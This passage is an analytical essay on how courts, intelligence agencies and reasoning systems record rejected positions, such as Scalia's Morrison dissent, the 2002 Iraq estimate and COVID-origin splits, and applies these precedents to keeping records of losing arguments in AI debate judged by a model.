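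The Court changed Justice O'Connor's proposal when it adopted it. Under her 1983 dissent, an undue burden would have triggered strict scrutiny, while in *Casey* in 1992 it was enough by itself to make a law invalid. The Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey* in 2022. A later majority can also be wrong, so a dissent that becomes law was not necessarily correct.

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), seven justices upheld a law that created independent counsels to investigate senior officials and protected them from dismissal without good cause. Scalia alone dissented, arguing that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who exercises it. The majority in *Slaughter* adopted much of this reasoning 38 years later and cited his dissent twice.

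His victory is only partial, because *Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners, but not *Morrison*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers, a group that included independent counsels. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld such protection for Federal Reserve governors.

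The Constitution had not been amended, but the Court had widened the president's power to fire officials in decisions in 2010 and 2020. None of the justices who decided *Morrison* was still serving. The public's view of independent counsels had changed too, and Congress let the law that created them expire in 1999 after a series of long and bitterly disputed investigations. Whether the FTC itself had changed is less clear. The government argued that the agency's powers had grown since 1935, which would mean that *Humphrey's Executor* was sound when decided but no longer applied. Roberts described the FTC's present powers at length, but he also wrote that it had exercised executive power even in 1935, which would mean that the decision was wrong from the beginning.

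*Humphrey's Executor* was also unanimous in its result, so it left no dissent to return to. The Supreme Court relied instead on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision that *Humphrey's Executor* had sharply narrowed, and on objections that Scalia and others had raised in later cases. An archive that linked each decision only to its own losing side would not have linked *Humphrey's Executor* to *Myers* or to the later objections.

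The table compares the justices who took part in each pair of cases.

| Dissent | Later decision | Years between | Original majority still serving | Original dissenters still serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black in *Betts* | *Gideon* | 21 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| O'Connor in *Akron* | *Casey* | 9 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Scalia in *Morrison* | *Slaughter*, in part | 38 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 |

Justices Blackmun and Stevens, the two remaining members of the *Akron* majority, did not sign the part of *Casey* that adopted O'Connor's test. In all three examples, then, the dissenting view won because new judges arrived, not because the old ones changed their minds. This is some reason to have a retained record reviewed by a different judge from the one who first rejected it. But a different judge may also have different values, and law often has no answer key to show which judge was right. An operator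 whose questions have checkable answers can test whether the new judge is better.

### Famous dissents are a selected sample

People remember these dissents because they succeeded. Justice Sutherland's 1937 dissent against a minimum wage for women is much less famous, since the country came to accept minimum wages. Anyone who judged dissents by the famous ones would greatly overestimate how often the minority turns out to be right.

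*On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent* (Krishnakumar, 2000) shows that few Supreme Court dissents become canonical. Krishnakumar treated a dissent as canonical if later opinions of the Court had referred to it favourably at least ten times. Her searches found 37 opinions that cited or quoted Justice Brandeis's 1928 dissent against wiretapping without a warrant, and 23 that cited or quoted Justice Holmes's 1905 defence of a limit on bakers' working hours. Few dissents outside the canonical group had more than three or four references. She began with dissents that were already famous or vindicated, so her figures don't show how often dissents succeed.

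Smelcer's data give a rough upper limit on the share of dissents vindicated by a formal overruling. She found 148 cases in which the Court had overruled a decision that had drawn a dissent, and pairing each case with the earlier dissents gave 288 pairs. That is 5% of the 5,795 dissents that Hinkle and Nelson counted, but some of the paired dissents date from before 1937 and fall outside that count. The true share was therefore probably below 5% at the time of her study. Later overrulings will add to it, and the figure leaves out views that prevailed in other ways.

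Some dissents also turned out to be right without becoming famous. In 1870 the Court held that Congress could not make paper money legal tender for existing debts. Justice Miller dissented, and about a year later the Court reversed itself on much the same reasoning without mentioning him. Krishnakumar attributes the omission to the Court's reluctance, before the 1930s, to admit mistakes. Two justices dissented in *Dred Scott* (1857), which denied citizenship to Black Americans. A civil war and a constitutional amendment overturned that ruling, so later judges had little need to cite the dissents. An archive that ranked its records by how often people used them would place all three dissents near the bottom.

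### The tests for overruling a precedent

Before the Court can adopt a dissent's view, somebody has to bring a new case, and the Court has to decide whether to keep its earlier ruling. Under *stare decisis*, judges normally follow precedent even when they would have decided the first case differently, so that people can rely on the law. Sotomayor quotes an earlier opinion that describes this as "sticking to some wrong decisions". The principle is weakest in constitutional cases, because Congress can't correct the Court's mistakes there by passing an ordinary law.

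To overrule a precedent, the justices look for reasons beyond thinking it wrong. *Slaughter* lists four factors, and the two sides disagreed about every one of them:

| Factor | Roberts, for overruling *Humphrey's Executor* | Sotomayor, against |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reasoning | It relabelled executive powers as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" | Those were established legal terms with a long history |
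| Consistency with other cases | Later decisions had undermined it, and the Court had applied it only once | Later decisions had repeatedly left it in place, and *Morrison* had extended it |
| Workability | Lower courts could not agree on which agencies it covered | It had worked for 90 years, until the Court's own recent orders caused confusion |
| Reliance | Congress had no right to rely on a power that belongs to the president | Congress had built dozens of agencies on it, and firms and citizens had planned around them |

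Nine experienced judges applied the same test to the same material and split six to three, so the factors don't determine the result. But they do require each side to address the same questions, including how a reversal would harm people who had relied on the old rule. A simple rerun of an AI debate would leave out that harm, because it would only compare which answer is better now.

### New evidence and excluded evidence

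Overruling changes a legal rule. A party who wants a court to reconsider the facts of one case has to use other procedures. The US federal rules for civil cases treat the two kinds of failure separately.

If a judgment was wrong when the court gave it, the losing party can ask for relief based on newly discovered evidence. The evidence generally must concern facts that existed at the time of the trial. The party must show that reasonable effort would not have turned it up in time to request a new trial, which has to be done within 28 days of the judgment. Courts also expect that the evidence would probably have changed the result. The party must ask for relief within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the judgment.

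A court can lift or modify an order that was right when it was made if circumstances have changed and enforcing it would no longer be fair. For example, a judge may have ordered a factory to filter its waste water, but the factory no longer produces any. The one-year limit does not apply here, which makes sense because the change may come decades later.

Neither procedure covers evidence that was available all along but that the trial judge refused to hear. Such evidence isn't newly discovered, and if nobody wrote it down, an appeal court can't tell whether the refusal mattered. Lawyers can put it on the record by making an offer of proof. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness what the night guard told her, the other side objects, and the judge rules that she may not answer. Out of the jury's hearing, the lawyer then states what she would have said, or questions her so that the court reporter can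 take down her answers. The appeal judges can then read the excluded testimony next to the objection and the ruling.

In the federal courts, a party who skips this step normally cannot challenge the exclusion on appeal, unless the substance of the evidence was obvious from the context. The rule gives the work to the person who knows the evidence best and has the strongest reason to preserve it. The trial judge also hears exactly what the ruling will exclude and can still change the ruling.

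An offer of proof may be a better model for AI debate than a dissent. A dissenting judge has usually considered the same arguments as the majority, while an offer of proof preserves something the decision-maker refused to consider. In the ice-cube debate, for example, the losing debater could have entered the salt objection in the record before the ruling, along with the reason nobody had examined it. This would not have broadened the judge's task.

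## How intelligence agencies record dissent

When US intelligence agencies disagree, they print the minority's view in the report that goes to the president. This is similar to an offer of proof, which puts excluded testimony in the same file as the ruling so that appeal judges find both. But a court's majority decides the case, while the agencies only advise, and the decision-makers may never read as far as the dissent.

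### How agencies write a joint estimate

The most formal joint report is a National Intelligence Estimate. The council that produces it leads analysis across the agencies, as the web page for the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* explains. The usual steps are these:

1. A senior officer of the council drafts the questions to answer, and the agencies comment on them.
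2. One or more analysts write a draft, which the council criticises.
3. Representatives of the agencies go through the draft line by line and say how confident they are in each main judgment.
4. The heads of the agencies approve the text.

An agency that can't accept a judgment can negotiate different wording or add its own view in a footnote, a sentence or a separate box. The text normally names the dissenting agency, so a reader can see whether it has special expertise, which the tally of a model vote doesn't show. Negotiation can hide a disagreement, because two agencies that expect different things may both accept the word "could".

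### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while Congress debated military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons programmes. The intelligence agencies finished it in less than three weeks. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, they had never devoted an estimate to the subject and had written no in-depth joint assessment of it since December 2000.

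The agencies agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but disagreed about its nuclear programme. Most judged that Iraq had started to rebuild the programme around the time UN inspectors left in 1998. They based much of this judgement on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought would become rotors in centrifuges for enriching uranium.

The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but found the evidence of a coherent programme inadequate. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ centrifuge specialists, also thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme. But it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding that programme, though on other grounds.

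The State Department's view of the tubes relied heavily on the Energy Department's technical analysis, so the two dissents were not independent. Counting the dissenting agencies would have overstated support for the dissent and missed its main strength, that it came from the specialists.

Three days after the classified estimate, the government published a public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text, in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, and its first paragraph refers readers to the State Department's alternative view. The white paper opens with "Iraq has continued" and omits the reference. An appendix published by the Parliament of Australia marks the passages of the classified judgments that the public version left out, including an admission that the agencies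 lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

| Dissent | Where the classified estimate put it | What the white paper kept |
|---|---|---|
| State: too little evidence of a coherent nuclear programme | A box at the end of the key judgments, with more detail later | The word "most" before "analysts" |
| Energy: the tubes are probably not for centrifuges | A sentence in brackets in the key judgments, with more detail later | "Some" specialists disagree, with no agency named |
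| State: reports that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | One sentence in a box about the tubes, some 60 pages after the reports themselves | Neither the reports nor the objection |
| Air Force: Iraq's new small drone is mainly for reconnaissance | A sentence in the key judgments | Nothing |

The misplaced sentence about uranium shows how a dissent can be recorded and still not reach the people who need it. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. White House officials acknowledged that July that neither he nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate; the objection to the uranium reports was in the part they had not read.

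The objection to the tubes was easier to find. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about them. He then presented the majority's case, although his own department's intelligence bureau had rejected it. So a decision-maker can also know about a dissent and discount it.

After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. No agency had dissented from the judgment that Iraq had those weapons, so a president who had studied every dissent would still have been misinformed about them. That makes it hard to say whether more prominent dissents would have changed the decision to invade.

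### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. It criticised the white paper for removing caveats and the names of dissenting agencies. It also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward their uncertainty. This can make a disputed claim look settled, because the second report cites the conclusion of the first but omits the footnote.

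In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found that the short daily briefings for senior officials had been more alarming and less nuanced than the estimate. Their repeated headlines gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were few sources. The commission recommended that the agencies encourage independent analysis and routinely generate alternative hypotheses.

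According to a research brief from the National Intelligence University, Congress's 2004 intelligence reform law required evaluations of whether reports properly expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 directive required analysts to express it properly. The brief lists the Iraq estimate among those that stated confidence levels without explaining them.

### What Directive 203 requires

The current version of that rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 and has amended several times since. Four of its requirements concern rejected positions.

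Intelligence reports should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious effects. They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make an alternative more or less likely.

Analysts should separate what their sources reported from what they themselves assumed or concluded. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the majority would have had to say how strong its nuclear case would be if the aluminum tubes were for rockets.

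**Confidence.** Analysts have to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Two people can both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one with high confidence because she knows the coin is fair and the other with low confidence because he has never seen it. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two.

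Analysts should state whether a report's main judgments match earlier published ones and, if they have changed, whether new information or different reasoning is responsible. They should also fully consider significant disagreements between agencies and tell readers about them.

Under the directive, reports should name indicators for every alternative they identify, but for the main judgments only "as appropriate". The directive doesn't assign anyone to watch for an indicator after publication, or specify what must happen if one appears. Analysts who think their agency has broken the standards can complain through its internal procedures. If those fail or would not keep the complaint confidential, they can go to an ombuds, an official who looks into such complaints independently. These rules do more to protect the quality of the original judgment than to provide for its later review.

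### Split judgments on the origin of COVID-19

The agencies' reports on the origin of COVID-19 show these rules in use. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) opens with what the agencies agreed on, including that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. It then describes their disagreement over whether the first human infection came from an animal or from a laboratory incident, which could include infection while collecting samples in the field, and presents the case for each explanation. This time the dissent appears on the first page, with a confidence level.

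Two years later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) named some of the agencies on each side. The split has changed twice since 2021:

| Most likely origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure to an animal | National Intelligence Council and four agencies, low confidence | The council and four agencies | The council and four agencies |
| Laboratory-associated incident | One agency (the FBI), moderate confidence | FBI and Energy Department | FBI, Energy Department and CIA (the CIA with low confidence) |
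| No conclusion | Three agencies | CIA and one other | Apparently one agency |

According to the 2023 report, the FBI and the Energy Department reached the same answer "for different reasons". This is useful to later readers because if new evidence refutes one agency's argument, the other's may survive. By contrast, the State Department's case against the Iraqi tubes would have weakened if the Energy Department's analysis had failed. But the public version of the 2023 report does not give the two agencies' reasons, so outsiders can't check how independent they are.

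The 2021 assessment also names evidence that could settle the question. Analysts would need to trace the path from an animal to the first human case, or learn that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. An annex lists questions about the earliest patients, the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets and the search for the virus's ancestors. The analysts expected that most of the answers would require China's cooperation, and naming the evidence is of little use if nobody can collect it.

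The report did not always follow the directive. It states that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered", which combines a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

### Why some agencies changed their answers

The origin of the virus is a past event, so the correct answer does not change over time. An agency that changes its answer has found new evidence, read the old evidence differently, or become more willing to commit to a conclusion.

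In early 2023, the Energy Department moved from being undecided about the origin of COVID-19 to favoring a laboratory origin. Press reports at the time said the department had low confidence in that conclusion and attributed the change to new intelligence, further study of the scientific literature and advice from outside experts. Sworn testimony from 2026 also attributes the change to information that surfaced in 2022 and remains classified.

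The CIA's change in January 2025, by contrast, was "not the result of any new intelligence", according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reports that CIA director William Burns had asked the agency's analysts and scientists for a clear determination after years without one. The CIA still considered both origins plausible.

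A National Intelligence Council memo from the same month says that the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position" and that agencies had evaluated new open-source information, reread earlier reporting and consulted experts. U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the memo through a lawsuit and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The public record doesn't show whether analysts came to see the old evidence differently or had leaned the same way for years and answered only when their director lowered the threshold for answering.

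According to the same memo, two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting. The government blacked out the agencies' names and the reporting, so readers can tell that new evidence existed but not which side it supported.

### Disputes in 2026 about the CIA's record

*Written Testimony of James E. Erdman III* (Paul, Johnson and Erdman, 2026) gives a fuller, though disputed, account of the CIA's position. Erdman is a CIA operations officer whose testimony two senators forwarded to the agency's director. He had spent a year on a task force set up by the director of national intelligence. He testified that ten people at the CIA re-examined the question in 2022, and that eight at first favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. He said managers told them to reassess after a new report arrived. By his account, a majority still favoured a laboratory origin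 in March 2023, including six of the seven technical experts, but managers changed the conclusion to say that the agency might never know the precise origin.

If this testimony is accurate, the published verdict of "undecided" hid a lopsided split inside one agency, much as a system that reports only the winning answer hides the margin. The CIA disputes the testimony, which a spokesperson called "dishonest political theater". Erdman heard some of the account from other whistleblowers, and he said the CIA had withheld documents that would have filled the gaps. He agreed with the press reports that the CIA's later change of position was not based on significant new information.

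Erdman also testified that the National Intelligence Council had settled its position by a vote in which five of six officers favoured a natural origin. His task force found no other document explaining the choice. Without the reasons, a later reviewer could not test the argument behind the vote. Erdman argued that managers should resolve disagreements instead of reporting how many analysts took each side. A single answer is easier to act on, but the Iraq estimate shows the risk of acting on the majority's answer while giving the objections little attention.

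In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records, including a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the public had not been able to read. Livermore's analysts found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* makes clear that they did not conclude a leak had happened. They gave equal weight to three possibilities: the release of a modified virus, the release of a natural one, and natural emergence outside a laboratory. According to Erdman, the joint reports of 2020 left the assessment out, and the 2021 report included it only in a classified annex.

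In the statement *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, the Director of National Intelligence treats a laboratory origin as established and accuses officials of suppressing it. U.S. Right to Know found that the statement went further than the records released with it, which show analysts debating several explanations. The statement also doesn't record each agency's view, as a joint assessment would, so it doesn't update the count of agencies holding each position.

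It also alleged that intelligence leaders had threatened to deny promotion to analysts who favoured a laboratory origin (The Washington Times, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but the incentive resembles the one that makes judges reluctant to dissent. If dissent harms people's careers, an archive will contain less of it, however carefully the agency files what it receives.

Access to the records was still in dispute in November. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) describes a retired officer's claim that intelligence reports on COVID's origin remained readable after redaction. The claim contradicts the government's position that it cannot release more.

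### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Split judgments record what each agency concluded. A method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses also records how each piece of evidence bears on every explanation, including the rejected ones. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter the habit of choosing a favourite explanation early and then looking for support. The method has eight steps:

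1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each, including evidence that one would expect to see but that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix, moving items that don't help to distinguish the hypotheses to a separate list.
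5. Judge the hypotheses by trying to disprove them, giving most attention to the evidence against each.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, not only the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course from the one expected.

In the fifth step of Heuer's method, analysts try to disprove each hypothesis instead of looking for support for their favourite. Evidence that fits one explanation may fit its rivals equally well, so the leading hypothesis is usually the one with the least evidence against it. In the eighth step, they list future events that would suggest their conclusion is wrong. These are in effect watch conditions, though Heuer designed the step for human analysts.

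The aluminium tubes make a small example. The marks below are simplified and illustrative, with C for consistent and I for inconsistent:

| Evidence as analysts saw it in 2002 | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq sought high-strength aluminium tubes | C | C |
| Their dimensions matched tubes Iraq had already used in rockets | I | C |
| Iraq wanted very large numbers of them | I | C |
| Iraq made little effort to hide the purchases | I | C |
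| The specifications seemed more exact than rockets needed | C | I |
| **Inconsistent items** | **3** | **1** |

The first row fits both hypotheses, so it doesn't help choose between them. The rocket hypothesis has fewer inconsistencies, but counting them treats each as equally strong, and the majority in 2002 gave great weight to the exact specifications.

Probabilities can show the effect of these weights. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the items are independent. Let each of the three items against centrifuges be twice as likely if the tubes are for rockets, and let the exact specifications be ten times as likely if they are for centrifuges. The odds in favour of centrifuges are then

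10 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 1.25,

or a probability of about 56%. One strong item has outweighed three weaker ones.

Suppose somebody then learns that rocket makers often demand such exact specifications. The factor of 10 falls to 1, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of rockets, and the probability of rockets rises to about 89%. The Silberman–Robb commission found that an American rocket used the same kind of aluminium with similar tolerances, and it faulted army analysts for not knowing this. Anyone who had stored the matrix could have corrected one row and seen the conclusion change. A note that some specialists disagreed would not have shown which fact to check.

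In the eighth step, analysts would have identified what to look for next, such as the tubes' use in a rocket factory. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and investigated the tubes. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence that the tubes were intended for anything but rockets. He also reported that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. The US agencies issued no revised estimate before the invasion began less than two weeks later.

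The method can't create evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. In June 2021 analysts from across the agencies spent two days applying it to the origin of COVID-19. They found that most reports were consistent with both explanations, and judged the rest not credible. The U.S. Intelligence Community also held a "Team A/Team B" exercise, a debate meant to strengthen the argument for each side. The agencies remained divided afterwards, but the exercise showed that arguing longer over the same reports was unlikely to settle the matter.

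### Experiments on the method

Experiments give little reason to think that the matrix makes analysts more accurate. In an early test, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in participants without professional experience of intelligence analysis.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use or not use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on a problem with a known statistical answer. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) also tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

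In a related analysis, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts' probability estimates. Those using the method were better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate than the comparison group. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, helped far more, cutting the average error by 61%.

These experiments measured how well people judged a question the first time. They did not test whether a stored matrix helps someone else find a mistake a year later, which matters most for a retained record. An operator could reasonably use the matrix to store evidence without expecting it to improve the original decision, but would still need to test whether it helps later reviewers find mistakes.

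### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, obliges the decision-maker to answer, unlike a footnote or a matrix. Employees can use it to send objections on important questions of foreign policy to the department's leadership. The Policy Planning Staff handles the messages, and the department's rules have long called for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules also forbid retaliation against the sender.

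The channel concerns policy, while a dissent in an estimate concerns facts and forecasts, but the obligation to reply could suit both. A reply records why the leadership rejected the objection, so a later reader can check whether that reason still holds. It also shows that somebody considered the objection. In the case of the sentence about African uranium, it was uncertain whether anyone had.

The State Department's Dissent Channel does not ensure that leaders agree or act in time. In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

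## What to record about a rejected position

A Dissent Channel reply or a judge's ruling on an AI debate may reject a position because of a claim that later turns out to be false. Someone then needs to be able to find every position rejected on that ground, so the operator should record the claims behind each rejection when the judge rules.

The following debate is invented, but its mathematics is real. In the spring of 2026, two debaters argue about how fast an algorithm can decide whether any three of n given points in the plane lie on one line. Known methods take about n² steps. The first debater says that an algorithm with an exponent below 2 exists and offers a two-page sketch of one. The opponent replies that the problem is "3SUM-hard". The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method also takes about n² steps, and according to the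 3SUM hypothesis no algorithm can lower the exponent. The judge accepts the hypothesis and rules for the opponent without examining the sketch.

We can connect the two problems by turning each number x into the point (x, x³). Three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on one line. For example, 1, 2 and −3 become (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which all lie on the line y = 7x − 6. A fast algorithm for finding three points on a line would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3SUM. This doesn't work in reverse, because most sets of points don't come from numbers in this way.

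The judge had good grounds for accepting the hypothesis. In a paper from the same year, Kuszmaul, Mathialagan and Vassilevska Williams still called it a long-standing barrier. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps. The refutation removed the judge's reason for rejecting the first debater's claim, but nobody had shown that the claim was true.

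### Seven fields

A record with seven fields would let a later judge see both of these things.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Some algorithm finds three points on a line in at most n^c steps, with c below 2 | What exactly did the judge reject? |
| Evidence | The full two-page sketch | Is there anything to check? |
| First independent answers | First debater yes, opponent no, judge no | Who held which view before hearing the others? |
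| Confidence | Judge: 90 out of 100 before the debate, 98 after | How sure was the judge, and did the debate change that? |
| Reason for rejection | The claim conflicts with the 3SUM hypothesis; nobody examined the sketch | Did the judge find a fault in the argument or set it aside? |
| Supporting assumptions | The 3SUM hypothesis (unproved); the link between the two problems (proved) | Which discovery would remove the reason for the ruling? |
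| Versions | Exact versions of both debaters and the judge, the judge's instructions, the date | Would a new judge differ from the old one? |

The record has to state the claim exactly because "a fast algorithm exists" could mean several things. Researchers had already found algorithms for 3SUM that were slightly faster than n², but the speedups were too small to change the exponent, so they were compatible with the hypothesis. A reader of a vague record couldn't tell whether the debater had claimed a larger speedup.

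A record should store the evidence separately from the conclusion, so that a later judge can reconsider one without relying on the other. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this separation with AI agents that fix software bugs. Each agent worked from a short summary of its current understanding, while an archive kept its original observations. In one version, the agent could also recover the observations behind finished work if something suggested that the work was wrong. This raised the share of 150 tasks solved from 80.0% to 86.9%, averaged over three runs, at almost the same cost. The agents were reopening their own recent work, so the result is only indirect evidence about archives that a different judge reads years later.

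The list includes first answers because, as described earlier, models give up correct answers during discussion, and it includes confidence because unsure human judges are wrong more often. If the operator assigns the sides of a debate, each model has to give its own answer before it learns which side it will argue.

Recording versions is difficult because, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, a company hosting a model can change it without changing its name. An operator may be unable to query last year's judge again, so they have to save its reasons when it rules.

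### Beliefs stored with their reasons

*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes how a program can keep track of reasons that later fail by storing each belief with its justifications. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. Each justification has two lists, and it is valid when the program currently believes everything on the first list and nothing on the second. A belief is "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none.

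The second list lets the program make assumptions it can later withdraw. In the 3SUM case, the justification for the hypothesis has "decades of failed attempts" on its first list and "a 3SUM algorithm with an exponent below 2 is known" on its second. The hypothesis stays in as long as no such algorithm is known. If one appears, the program marks the hypothesis as out and checks everything that depended on it.

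| Belief | Justified by | Before October 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3SUM algorithm with an exponent below 2 is known | The published algorithm | Out | In |
| The 3SUM hypothesis holds | Failed attempts, as long as no such algorithm is known | In | Out |
| No fast algorithm for points exists | The hypothesis and the link between the problems | In | Out |
| The debater's sketch is correct | A successful check | Out | Out |
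| A fast algorithm for points exists | The correctness of the sketch | Out | Out |

Doyle stressed that "in" and "out" do not mean true and false. After October, "a fast algorithm exists" and "no fast algorithm exists" are both out, because the program has no valid reason for either. An open question should be recorded this way, but a store that could only mark claims as true or false would have to mark one of them true.

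The result depends on how the operator writes the justifications. If the operator had let the unchecked sketch justify the debater's claim whenever "no fast algorithm exists" was out, then in October the claim would have come back in without anyone reading the sketch. Doyle's system allows either design, but requiring a check is safer for positions that a judge never examined.

Doyle also described how to store a ranked list of alternatives when a program may later return to a rejected one. An alternative can be rejected because something rules it out or only because a higher-ranked one is available. If the reason for ruling out a higher-ranked alternative fails, the program returns to that alternative. An outvoted answer is usually rejected for the second reason, since other answers got more votes but nobody ruled it out. The debater's claim was ruled out, and the record should show what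 ruled it out.

To find every ruling that depended on the 3SUM hypothesis, a program also needs links from the hypothesis to those rulings. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* describes a node that lists both the justifications supporting it and the justifications it supports. An operator can use the second list to go straight from the failed hypothesis to the affected rulings.

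In 1986 Johan de Kleer published an assumption-based version of the truth maintenance system. It labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it, so a reader can see which conclusions would still hold if an assumption turned out to be false.

Suppose the opponent had made a second argument, about algorithms that learn about the points only by asking on which side of the line through two points a third one lies. For points of the form (x, x³), the answer depends only on the order of the three numbers and the sign of their sum. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite proofs that algorithms limited to such tests need about n² of them to solve 3SUM. "No fast algorithm exists" would then have two labels:

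- {the 3SUM hypothesis}
- {the algorithm uses only side-of-line tests}

The October discovery removes the first label but not the second. The new 3SUM algorithm gets around the old limit by using operations other than side-of-line tests, including matrix multiplication. A later judge could therefore first check which operations the debater's sketch uses, because a sketch that uses only side-of-line tests must be wrong.

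### Three arguments and a reinstatement

Phan Minh Dung's argumentation frameworks, published in 1995, record which arguments attack which and leave out their contents. Under the most cautious of his rules, we start by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks. We then reject any argument that an accepted one attacks, accept any argument if we have rejected all its attackers, and repeat these two steps.

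The invented debate has these arguments:

- **A:** The sketch describes a fast algorithm for points, so one exists.
- **B:** The 3SUM hypothesis rules out such an algorithm.
- **C:** A 3SUM algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992 exists, so the hypothesis is false.

B attacks A, and C attacks B.

| Arguments available | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | None |
| A and B | B | A |
| A, B and C | A and C | B |

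C reinstates A by defeating B, the only argument that attacks A, although C contains nothing about points or the sketch. If a reader now finds a mistake in the sketch, that is a fourth argument, D, which attacks A. We then accept C and D and reject A and B.

The example leaves out that A also attacks B, since the 3SUM hypothesis is false if the sketch is correct. When two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the cautious rule accepts neither. The judge chose between them by trusting a hypothesis that had survived decades of attempts to disprove it more than an unchecked sketch. That preference was sensible, but neither argument contains it, so it will be lost unless the judge's reason is recorded. With C added, we still reject B and accept A.

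### Reinstated or vindicated

A position is reinstated when the reason for rejecting it no longer holds, and vindicated when somebody shows that it is correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams distinguish between the two, writing that their result gives no faster algorithm for problems only known to be 3SUM-hard, and that it is "now open" whether a fast algorithm can find three points on a line.

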